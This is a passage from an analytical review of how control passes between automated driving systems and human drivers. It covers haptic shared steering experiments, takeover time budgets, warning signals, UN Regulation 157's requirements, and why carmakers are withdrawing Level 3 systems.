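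With the adaptive system, drivers stayed closer to the centreline, used half the force or less, and trusted the system more. They rated their workload reliably lower overall, but the difference almost disappeared when the images came quickly, which is when a soldier would most need relief. They did not get reliably better at spotting threats.

The improvement in steering is harder to interpret because the researchers imitated a sensor error by having the automation follow a line 1 metre to the side of the centreline. Drivers had to pull against it to stay in the middle. Luo and colleagues credit the better steering under high workload to stronger help from the automation, but stronger help would have pulled the truck further off course. The drop in drivers' torque suggests that the automation was usually giving way to them. If the driver's push roughly balanced the automation's pull, β must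 have averaged about 0.5 with the fast images and 0.4 with the slow ones. A system with β fixed at 0.5 might therefore have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

The workload estimate was also rough. When Luo and colleagues tested it on people whose data they had not used for training, it recognised moderate and high workload correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. They chose the values of β by hand and suggest looking for better ones.

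The track had no obstacles, so the experiment could not test the system's most worrying feature. Suppose an overloaded soldier looks up from the images, sees a person in the road whom the automation has missed, and turns the wheel sharply. The software still counts the time she spent looking away, so β is near its maximum and the motor resists her most strongly when she needs to override the automation.

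### Taking over by degrees

Haptic sharing could also ease the takeover in a car that normally drives itself. In a 2019 experiment at Delft University of Technology, van Dintel and colleagues analysed 600 takeovers by 30 people in a moving simulator. The car drove at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway while its driver played Angry Birds on a touchscreen. A stationary vehicle then appeared in the lane, and the driver had 5 or 7 seconds to change lanes.

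Each driver made ten takeovers with each kind of transfer. In traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver turned the wheel firmly or braked. In the haptic version, it steered less strongly from that moment but kept helping. If the driver began to change lanes, the motor guided the wheel along a smooth path into the next lane. This help stayed on unless the driver switched it off.

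With haptic help, drivers steered earlier onto a path that would clear the stationary vehicle, and swerved less sharply. Their sideways position also varied less during the manoeuvre, which van Dintel and colleagues take as a sign of steadier steering. But they passed closer to the vehicle. The closer pass and the smaller variation may be connected, since a car that moves less far across the road also varies less in its sideways position.

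The guidance probably caused the close passes. The researchers had programmed every assisted lane change to take 4 seconds. With a 5-second budget, drivers first acted after 1.98 seconds on average, which left about 3 seconds, so the car reached the obstacle while the motor was still guiding it across. Drivers who wanted to move over faster had to push against the wheel, and the opposing torques were reliably larger with the 5-second budget than with the 7-second one. Van Dintel and colleagues recommend adapting the path to the urgency.

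Four takeovers under traded control ended in a collision, compared with one under haptic control. This difference is weak evidence about the haptic system, because all five collisions happened when the driver failed to react in time, and both systems behaved alike until the driver reacted. If each collision were equally likely under either system, at least four of the five would occur under traded control about 19 per cent of the time. Traded control also had more urgent cases, because a fault delayed the request by 2 seconds in 45 takeovers that should have given drivers 7 seconds to take over. The researchers analysed those with the 5-second cases.

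Fading the automation out gradually may add little beyond keeping it on until the driver starts to steer. Van Dintel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda in which the automation's strength fell steadily after the driver began to steer. The car held its lane better than when the automation switched off at the moment of the takeover request, but not reliably better than when the automation waited for the driver's first input and then switched off. Much of the benefit may come from ensuring that either the automation or the driver is always steering.

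*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes a more flexible transfer, in which the automation gives up control according to how well the driver is steering. It finishes the transfer in a way that suits the driver's usual style, leaving little to correct. In computer simulations of a standard lane-change test, this kept the vehicle more stable and closer to its path than conventional transfers did. The researchers plan to test it next with human drivers, whose hesitation and overcorrection make takeovers difficult.

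### When sharing helps most drivers but not all

Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a takeover in which the car shared both steering and braking with the driver. Half of the software's command came from the driver's wheel and pedals, and half came from a model based on an experienced driver's recorded drive. The system was not haptic, so drivers could not feel the model's half through the controls and had to judge it from the way the car moved.

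The 32 participants, aged 22 to 34, followed another car through simulated city traffic while monitoring the automation. The car in front braked as hard as possible, one second after the takeover request in the ordinary scenario and at the same moment as the request in the urgent one. Each person faced both scenarios with shared control and with a complete transfer to manual driving.

On average, the minimum time to collision was reliably longer with sharing in both scenarios. Two other measures, of how long and how severely drivers came close to a collision, did not reliably improve. Sharing made drivers more alike in the ordinary scenario, but in the urgent one it made them differ more on those two measures.

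In the urgent scenario, shared control still improved the minimum time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, changed it little for five and worsened it for one. Zhou and colleagues say that several drivers crashed with shared control. This is compatible with only one driver doing worse, because a driver who crashed with both systems would have a minimum of zero each time and count as unchanged.

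The driver who did worse braked 0.8 seconds sooner with sharing, but not effectively, and reported a much higher workload. Zhou and colleagues conclude that mental overload leads to poor results and that training could help. One driver is very little evidence for this. A simpler problem is that the car halved the effect of the driver's pedal input. If she pressed the brake fully and the model did not brake, the car would brake at half strength. A driver who has just begun to take over has no time to find this out.

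### When driver and automation steer for opposite sides

Sharing works badly if the driver steers left round an obstacle and the automation steers right. Either path would be safe, but a compromise between them leads straight into the obstacle.

The spring model shows why. If the driver's arms and the motor both act like springs, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle, the wheel settles at an average weighted by their stiffness:

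Wheel angle = (driver's stiffness × driver's angle + motor's stiffness × automation's angle) / (driver's stiffness + motor's stiffness)

Suppose the driver is steering for 10 degrees to the left and the automation for 10 degrees to the right. If her arms and the motor act as equally stiff springs, the wheel stays straight. If she tenses her arms until they are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel turns 5 degrees to the left, half of what she intended.

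Bhardwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by having the automation plan a new path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's current angle. Once the driver had begun to turn left, the next plan was more likely to go left too. The truck travelled 3 metres between plans, but a car at 120 km/h would travel 10 metres, so the driver could feel a wrong push over more of the space she had left.

In *Towards Explainable Robots*, Izadi (2022) created such conflicts on purpose. In a fixed simulator, 27 people drove past obstacles at 47 km/h and were told to pass 60 per cent of them on the opposite side from the automation. Izadi compared three forms of haptic sharing. The first gave priority to the driver's steering, the second gave priority to the automation's, and the third, an adaptive version, shifted the balance according to how firmly the driver gripped the wheel.

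Izadi found that the adaptive version was best overall at resolving conflicts while keeping the vehicle safe. But a message on the screen told drivers which way to turn and how firmly to grip, so their grip was a much clearer signal than it would be on a road. A startled driver may grip the wheel hard whether she is steering towards safety or into another car.

Izadi also had software learn how a particular driver tends to settle such disagreements, so the automation could adapt to her. This resolved conflicts in computer simulations. In a real emergency, the software would have to recognise the driver's choice within a fraction of a second, possibly before she has made one.

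### Fighting the wheel, or leaning on it

Even when the driver and the automation are following the same route, they may differ on when to turn or how sharply. The soldiers who used the steerable waypoint at Fort Bliss complained of fighting their robot, and van Dintel and colleagues' drivers had to push against a lane change that was too slow for them. But more force does not always bother people. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsoi and colleagues in which a haptic system made the wheel heavier at the start of a lane change. Drivers kept their lane better than with manual steering and still felt comfortable and in control.

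Drivers' feelings may be a poor guide to what they can do. In van Dintel and colleagues' experiment, people rated haptic and traded control as about equally useful and satisfying, although they drove differently with each. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) sets out to compare drivers' feelings with their behaviour directly. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset and steer manually, with haptic sharing, and with traded control. They rate from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control over the vehicle, and the researchers relate these ratings to the participants' steering. The car controls its own speed throughout, so the experiment covers only steering.

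A driver who never fights the wheel may instead rely on it too much. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues found plenty of evidence that haptic sharing improves driving in the short term, but little on whether people come to depend on it or lose their skills over months of use. The experiments above lasted only minutes or hours, so they don't answer this either.

One way to limit dependence would be to reduce the help as the driver improves. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that teaches people to drive fast on a racetrack, with motor assistance that fades according to the learner's performance. It was tested with human drivers. Unlike racetrack learners, who are trying to manage without help, commuters may be happy to keep using it indefinitely.

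### A driver who is reading

Haptic sharing works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. A Level 3 driver may be holding a book or a tablet, so she cannot feel the automation's steering or add to it. Requiring her to hold the wheel would remove much of the benefit of Level 3.

Sharing can begin only after the driver has responded to the takeover request, so it does not shorten the takeover time. In the Delft experiment, drivers with a 5-second time budget first acted after 1.98 seconds with haptic sharing and 2.07 seconds with traded control, and the difference was not reliable. Sharing can, however, improve how the driver uses the takeover buffer.

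A driver who is already steering has an advantage in a sudden emergency. *Buzz Buzz* cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink (2011) in which drivers were 1.4 seconds from hitting an obstacle. They hit it 15.2 per cent of the time with haptic sharing, compared with 21.2 per cent when they steered manually. The average driver in the Delft experiment, who was not already steering, took more than 1.4 seconds to touch the controls, so she would have reached the obstacle first.

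Sharing also assumes that the automation can still help with the steering, but takeovers often happen because it can't. If the cameras have failed or the lane markings have disappeared, the motor may guide the driver towards the wrong place, just as Griffiths and Gillespie's automation pulled people towards obstacles it could not detect. The car would then have to detect how much information it has lost and reduce the motor's force or switch it off.

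Haptic sharing therefore suits drivers who are busy but still holding the wheel, such as a soldier who steers while searching for threats or a Level 2 driver who has to supervise the automation. A Level 3 driver who is holding a book still needs a signal that brings her attention back to the road in time.

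## Redesigning the request to take over

Designers can change when the takeover request comes, what form it takes, and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

### A new time budget for each takeover

Experimenters usually give every driver the same time budget. Liang and colleagues propose in their 2026 review that the car should calculate a new one for each takeover:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

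The car predicts the takeover time from what it can detect about the driver and the traffic, and its designers choose the buffer in advance. Any error in the prediction then lengthens or shortens the buffer:

Actual buffer = planned buffer + predicted takeover time − actual takeover time

Suppose the car predicts a takeover time of 2.5 seconds and its designers have chosen a buffer of 6 seconds, so it issues the request 8.5 seconds before the hazard. If the driver takes 5 seconds to act, she has 3.5 seconds left, or about 117 metres at 120 km/h. If she takes 8.5 seconds, she has no time left. The dangerous error is to predict too short a takeover time, because a driver who acts sooner than predicted just has extra time.

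With today's predictions, most drivers would get almost the same time budget. The best model in the Delft team's prediction study explained 14 per cent of the variation in takeover times, which had a standard deviation of about 1.31 seconds. The spread of its predictions would therefore be only about:

√0.14 × 1.31 ≈ 0.5 seconds

A carmaker might get most of the benefit by giving every driver a longer fixed time budget and adjusting it for the car's speed.

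### What the 2025 experiment could test

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, by the same Delft team, addresses how long the buffer should be. It uses the set-up of the prediction study, in which 57 drivers each took over nine times in varying traffic, with 7 seconds to avoid a crash. The car travelled at 100 km/h and signalled the request with three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen.

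After each takeover, drivers rated their satisfaction and their sense of risk. They also used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

Nobody crashed. Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked most gently. Minimum time to collision and how sharply drivers steered did not differ reliably between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The researchers conclude that 5 to 6 seconds is best.

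But every driver had a time budget of 7 seconds, so only those who acted within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. The experiment therefore compared quick drivers with slow ones. The quick drivers may have been more skilled or had less traffic around them, and dense traffic was associated with harder braking and lower satisfaction. Giving slow drivers a longer buffer might not make them drive like quick ones. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, which the paper cites, denser traffic led to more abrupt driving even when drivers had 10 seconds.

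The experiment also can't show that the benefit levels off at 5 to 6 seconds, because a driver would have had to act in less than one second to get a buffer longer than 6 seconds.

The slider answers are more useful because they show what slow drivers wanted as well as quick ones. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. When the researchers grouped the takeovers by how long they took, the preferred time budgets fell close to a line:

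Preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

By this formula, a driver who took 2 seconds to act wanted a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who took 5 seconds wanted about 10.4. The researchers turned these preferences into a rule. The car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

This rule has an awkward jump. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a time budget of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds, gets only 8.40 seconds, almost a second less.

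The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. That was easy to achieve, since the researchers had derived the rule from those preferences and most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds. A fixed time budget of 8.5 or 9 seconds might have done as well, but the paper does not report that comparison. The researchers acknowledge that none of the participants drove with an adaptive time budget.

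Li and colleagues (2021) came closer to a direct test by offering drivers planned buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The Delft team's two papers describe the result differently. The 2025 paper reports that every takeover succeeded and that drivers liked 4 seconds best, while the 2026 review reports that 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset limit. Neither paper identifies 5 or 6 seconds as the best choice.

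### Where the six-second buffer comes from

In the 2026 review, Liang and colleagues also estimate a buffer from ten experiments by other researchers, including Melcher and colleagues (2015) and Du and colleagues (2020). Each experiment had led to a recommended time budget, from which they subtracted the experiment's typical takeover time. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

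The last column below repeats the calculation and gives the same average.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested | Time budget recommended | Takeover time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | At least 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Melcher and colleagues | 10 s | 10 s | 3.50 s | 6.50 s |
| Körber and colleagues | 7 s | More than 7 s | 3.10 s | 3.90 s |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s | 5.59 s |
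| Wan and Wu | 3 to 60 s | 10 s | 2.50 s | 7.50 s |
| Du and colleagues | 4, 7 s | 7 s | 2.50 s | 4.50 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 s | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 s | 7 s | 1.79 s | 5.21 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 s | At least 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 to 15 s | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended time budget was the longest one tested or the only one. If Dogan and colleagues had tested 12 seconds as well as 4 and 8, they might have recommended 12, and the average buffer would have been longer. The calculation also treats three recommended minimums as exact values. Leaving out Wu and colleagues lowers the average from 6.00 to 5.3 seconds. The average therefore mostly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test, and does not establish the best buffer.

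The ratio, which sets the buffer at two to three times the driver's action time, is no better supported. It would give a driver who needs 8 seconds to act a buffer of 16 to 24 seconds, while the team's own 2025 rule would give her 5.30 seconds. Drivers in the 2025 experiment who took longer to act wanted slightly shorter buffers.

Every recommendation in the table left the typical driver about 4 seconds or more after she had acted, so a carmaker that plans for a shorter buffer would have little research to rely on.

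### Lights, sounds and vibrations

The form of the request affects how soon drivers respond. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested visual, audible and vibrating requests, alone and in combination, while drivers talked on the phone or watched a video. The takeovers were urgent and the traffic was light. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times.

| Request | During a phone conversation | During a video |
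|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

On average, drivers responded faster to every pair of signals than to any single signal. They saved about 0.3 seconds, or 10 metres at 120 km/h, and a third signal brought no further gain. Takeover times also varied less with two signals, with standard deviations of 0.80 to 1.08 seconds, compared with 1.09 to 1.35 for one signal, so the slower drivers may have gained the most.

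The ranking of the single signals is less certain. Their averages differed by at most about a quarter of a second, while drivers given the same signal often differed by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues' pooled data suggest that including a sound has a larger benefit, of between half a second and 1.4 seconds. The benefit probably depends on where the driver is looking, since someone bent over a book could miss a symbol on the dashboard.

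A better signal can only get the driver to start responding sooner. The information in the signal may matter more than whether the driver hears or feels it. A picture of the coming hazard probably helped drivers in Knodler and colleagues' study notice far more hazards than drivers in Vlakveld and colleagues' study, who also had 6 seconds.

### Warning the driver twice

Some designers split the request into two signals, one telling the driver to prepare and a later one telling her to take over. A car approaching mapped roadworks could give the first signal 30 seconds before it reaches them and the second 15 seconds later. In between, the driver could put down her tablet and look at the traffic.

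The first signal comes during what *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* calls the comfort buffer, when the driver does not yet have to act. The rest of the takeover buffer is the safety buffer, the time she needs to complete the manoeuvre.

The danger is that drivers will wait for the second signal. The drivers in Petersen and colleagues' experiment seem to have done this when they knew an instruction would follow the first warning, and they got closer to the obstacle as a result. If the gap between the signals is long, drivers could also stop paying attention again. The Delft paper cites an experiment in which satisfaction was highest with a 7-second interval, while a 9-second interval led drivers to pay more attention to their non-driving task.

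Two-stage requests should therefore work best for planned handoffs. If the car detects a problem only 7 seconds ahead, a signal to prepare uses up time the driver could spend taking over.

Regulators have chosen a different kind of staging, in which the first signal is already a request to take over and later signals are stronger. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that drive themselves on motorways. It requires a visual signal together with a sound or a warning the driver can feel, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that two signals work better than one. If the driver does not respond, the car must intensify the request within 4 seconds of starting it and include a warning she can feel, unless the car is standing still.

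### Checking that someone can take over

No signal will help much if the driver is asleep or has left her seat. Tiredness also makes takeovers worse. When Feldhütter and colleagues, whom the Delft paper cites, gave drivers 5 seconds to take over, tired drivers braked harder, steered less suitable paths and ran a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

A car that monitors its driver could warn her before she becomes too tired, but it should not simply hand over control when it detects a problem. Merat and colleagues' simulator handed over control when it detected that drivers had looked away from the road. These drivers were the least ready to drive, and they were slow to look back.

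The United Nations regulation requires the car to keep driving while it checks whether the driver is available. The car must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. When it judges her unavailable, it must warn her immediately, then request a takeover if she has not responded within 15 seconds. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her seat belt, it must request a takeover immediately.

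Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that she is available. The car could take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warn her for 15 seconds, and then request a takeover for 10 seconds before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it travels about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is safe only if the automation can handle everything it meets on the way.

Being available is also a much lower standard than being aware of the road, since a person absorbed in a film still blinks and moves her head. The regulation therefore has a stricter test for the handoff. If the driver responds to a request only by taking the wheel, the automation may switch off only after the car has confirmed that she is attentive, for example by detecting that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. But a driver can pass this test as soon as she looks up, while Lu and colleagues' viewers were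 still learning about the traffic after many seconds.

The car must also shut down any film or game on its built-in screens when it requests a takeover. It cannot remove a paperback or tablet from the driver's hands, and Zhang and colleagues found that holding such items slows takeovers.

### When the driver does not respond

In most takeover experiments, a driver who did nothing hit the obstacle. A car that can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre stops by itself, so a late response from the driver no longer leads to a crash.

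The United Nations regulation requires such a manoeuvre. After requesting a takeover, the car has to keep driving and wait at least 10 seconds before it begins the manoeuvre, unless it or its automation has a severe failure. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while it slows down.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. If it keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the shortest possible time budget at a speed of *v* metres per second is:

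10 + *v* / (2 × 4)

At 130 km/h this is 14.5 seconds, or 524 metres. At 60 km/h it is 12.1 seconds, or about 200 metres. Both are much longer than the 7 seconds common in experiments. (A car that slows down during the request could make it somewhat later.)

For an unplanned event, the regulation sets no minimum warning time and only requires the car to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. But the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane at any speed at which the automation operates. An approved car should therefore be able to stop before hitting the broken-down lorry in the earlier example. Even in the 5-second version of Gold and colleagues' experiment, where the crash appeared 167 metres ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h, the car could have stopped in time by immediately braking at only 3.3 m/s².

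If the car would have stopped safely on its own, a driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves without checking her mirror may do more harm than one who never looks up from her book. The regulation lets the car weaken or block the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Designers may also have less reason to rush drivers.

The manoeuvre cannot remove all of the danger. After a severe failure, the car may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, so whether it crashes may again depend on how the driver responds.

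Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous. A driver who approaches the stopped car at 130 km/h, reacts after 2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 180 metres to stop, and may not have that much if the car is just beyond a bend. For this reason, the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. These cars still stop in their own lane if they have no gap in the traffic or nowhere to go. Takeover experiments measure what the automated car's driver does, so they can't show how often another vehicle would hit the stopped car.

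### How the ten-second rule compares with the experiments

The regulation gives drivers at least 10 seconds before the car may begin stopping. This differs from the time budget in experiments, which ends when the car reaches a hazard. Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10 seconds, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*.

Nearly all alert drivers in an urgent situation would act within 10 seconds. On the log-normal curve for Körber and colleagues' young drivers, about a quarter would not have acted after 4 seconds, when the car must intensify its request, and about 1 in 500 would not have acted after 10 seconds.

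Without urgency, more drivers would miss the limit. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds, so a car that began to stop after 10 seconds would have braked while a healthy driver was still getting ready. Drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may hurry even less. They still have some reason to respond, because the regulation requires them to restart the engine after such a stop before they can use the automation again.

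Ten seconds is enough for the drivers in Samuel and colleagues' study, who needed 8 to anticipate hidden hazards, but not for those in Merat and colleagues' study, who needed 35 to 40 to steer steadily. The regulation allows the car to keep helping with the steering after the driver has taken over, gradually reducing its corrections.

### Why carmakers are withdrawing Level 3

The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited cars to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. But countries have to change their own laws before drivers can use such systems, and only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, according to S&P Global.

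BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both dropped Level 3 from their updated flagship models, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its system in 2025.

Ford and General Motors are still going ahead with eyes-off driving. Ford plans to offer its system on affordable electric cars, and Honda has also announced a system, according to *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow*, a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE in February 2026. Mercedes-Benz told Reuters that it plans to return with an improved system in a few years.

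The companies that withdrew have mostly given commercial reasons. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Mercedes-Benz halted its US programme because limits on speed, conditions and location had reduced demand. Stellantis was concerned about cost and demand as well as technical difficulty.

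Level 3 systems are expensive for both makers and buyers. In an industry survey, the consultancy McKinsey found that a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Buyers in Germany paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that, until recently, worked only in good weather on approved motorways at up to 60 km/h.

S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable when Level 3 is active, but a law journal article cited in the TimesLIVE report calls the question of responsibility murky. The handoff makes liability harder to settle because, as Liang and colleagues point out, after a crash the driver could blame the carmaker for requesting a takeover too late, and the carmaker could blame the driver for responding too slowly.

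None of the three companies has publicly given the danger of handoffs as its main reason for withdrawing, but Reuters reports that some industry executives and experts consider passing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe. Handoffs may also have hurt sales indirectly. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons the systems disappointed customers, and a driver who is repeatedly asked to take over has little uninterrupted time to read.

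BMW and Mercedes-Benz are now putting more effort into hands-off Level 2 systems, which are cheaper and keep the driver responsible, including for noticing the automation's mistakes.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that a Level 3 car must keep driving for at least 6 seconds after it warns the driver, and probably for much longer. He thinks it makes more sense for carmakers to offer Level 4, in which the car never depends on a human to take over, wherever conditions allow it to be useful.
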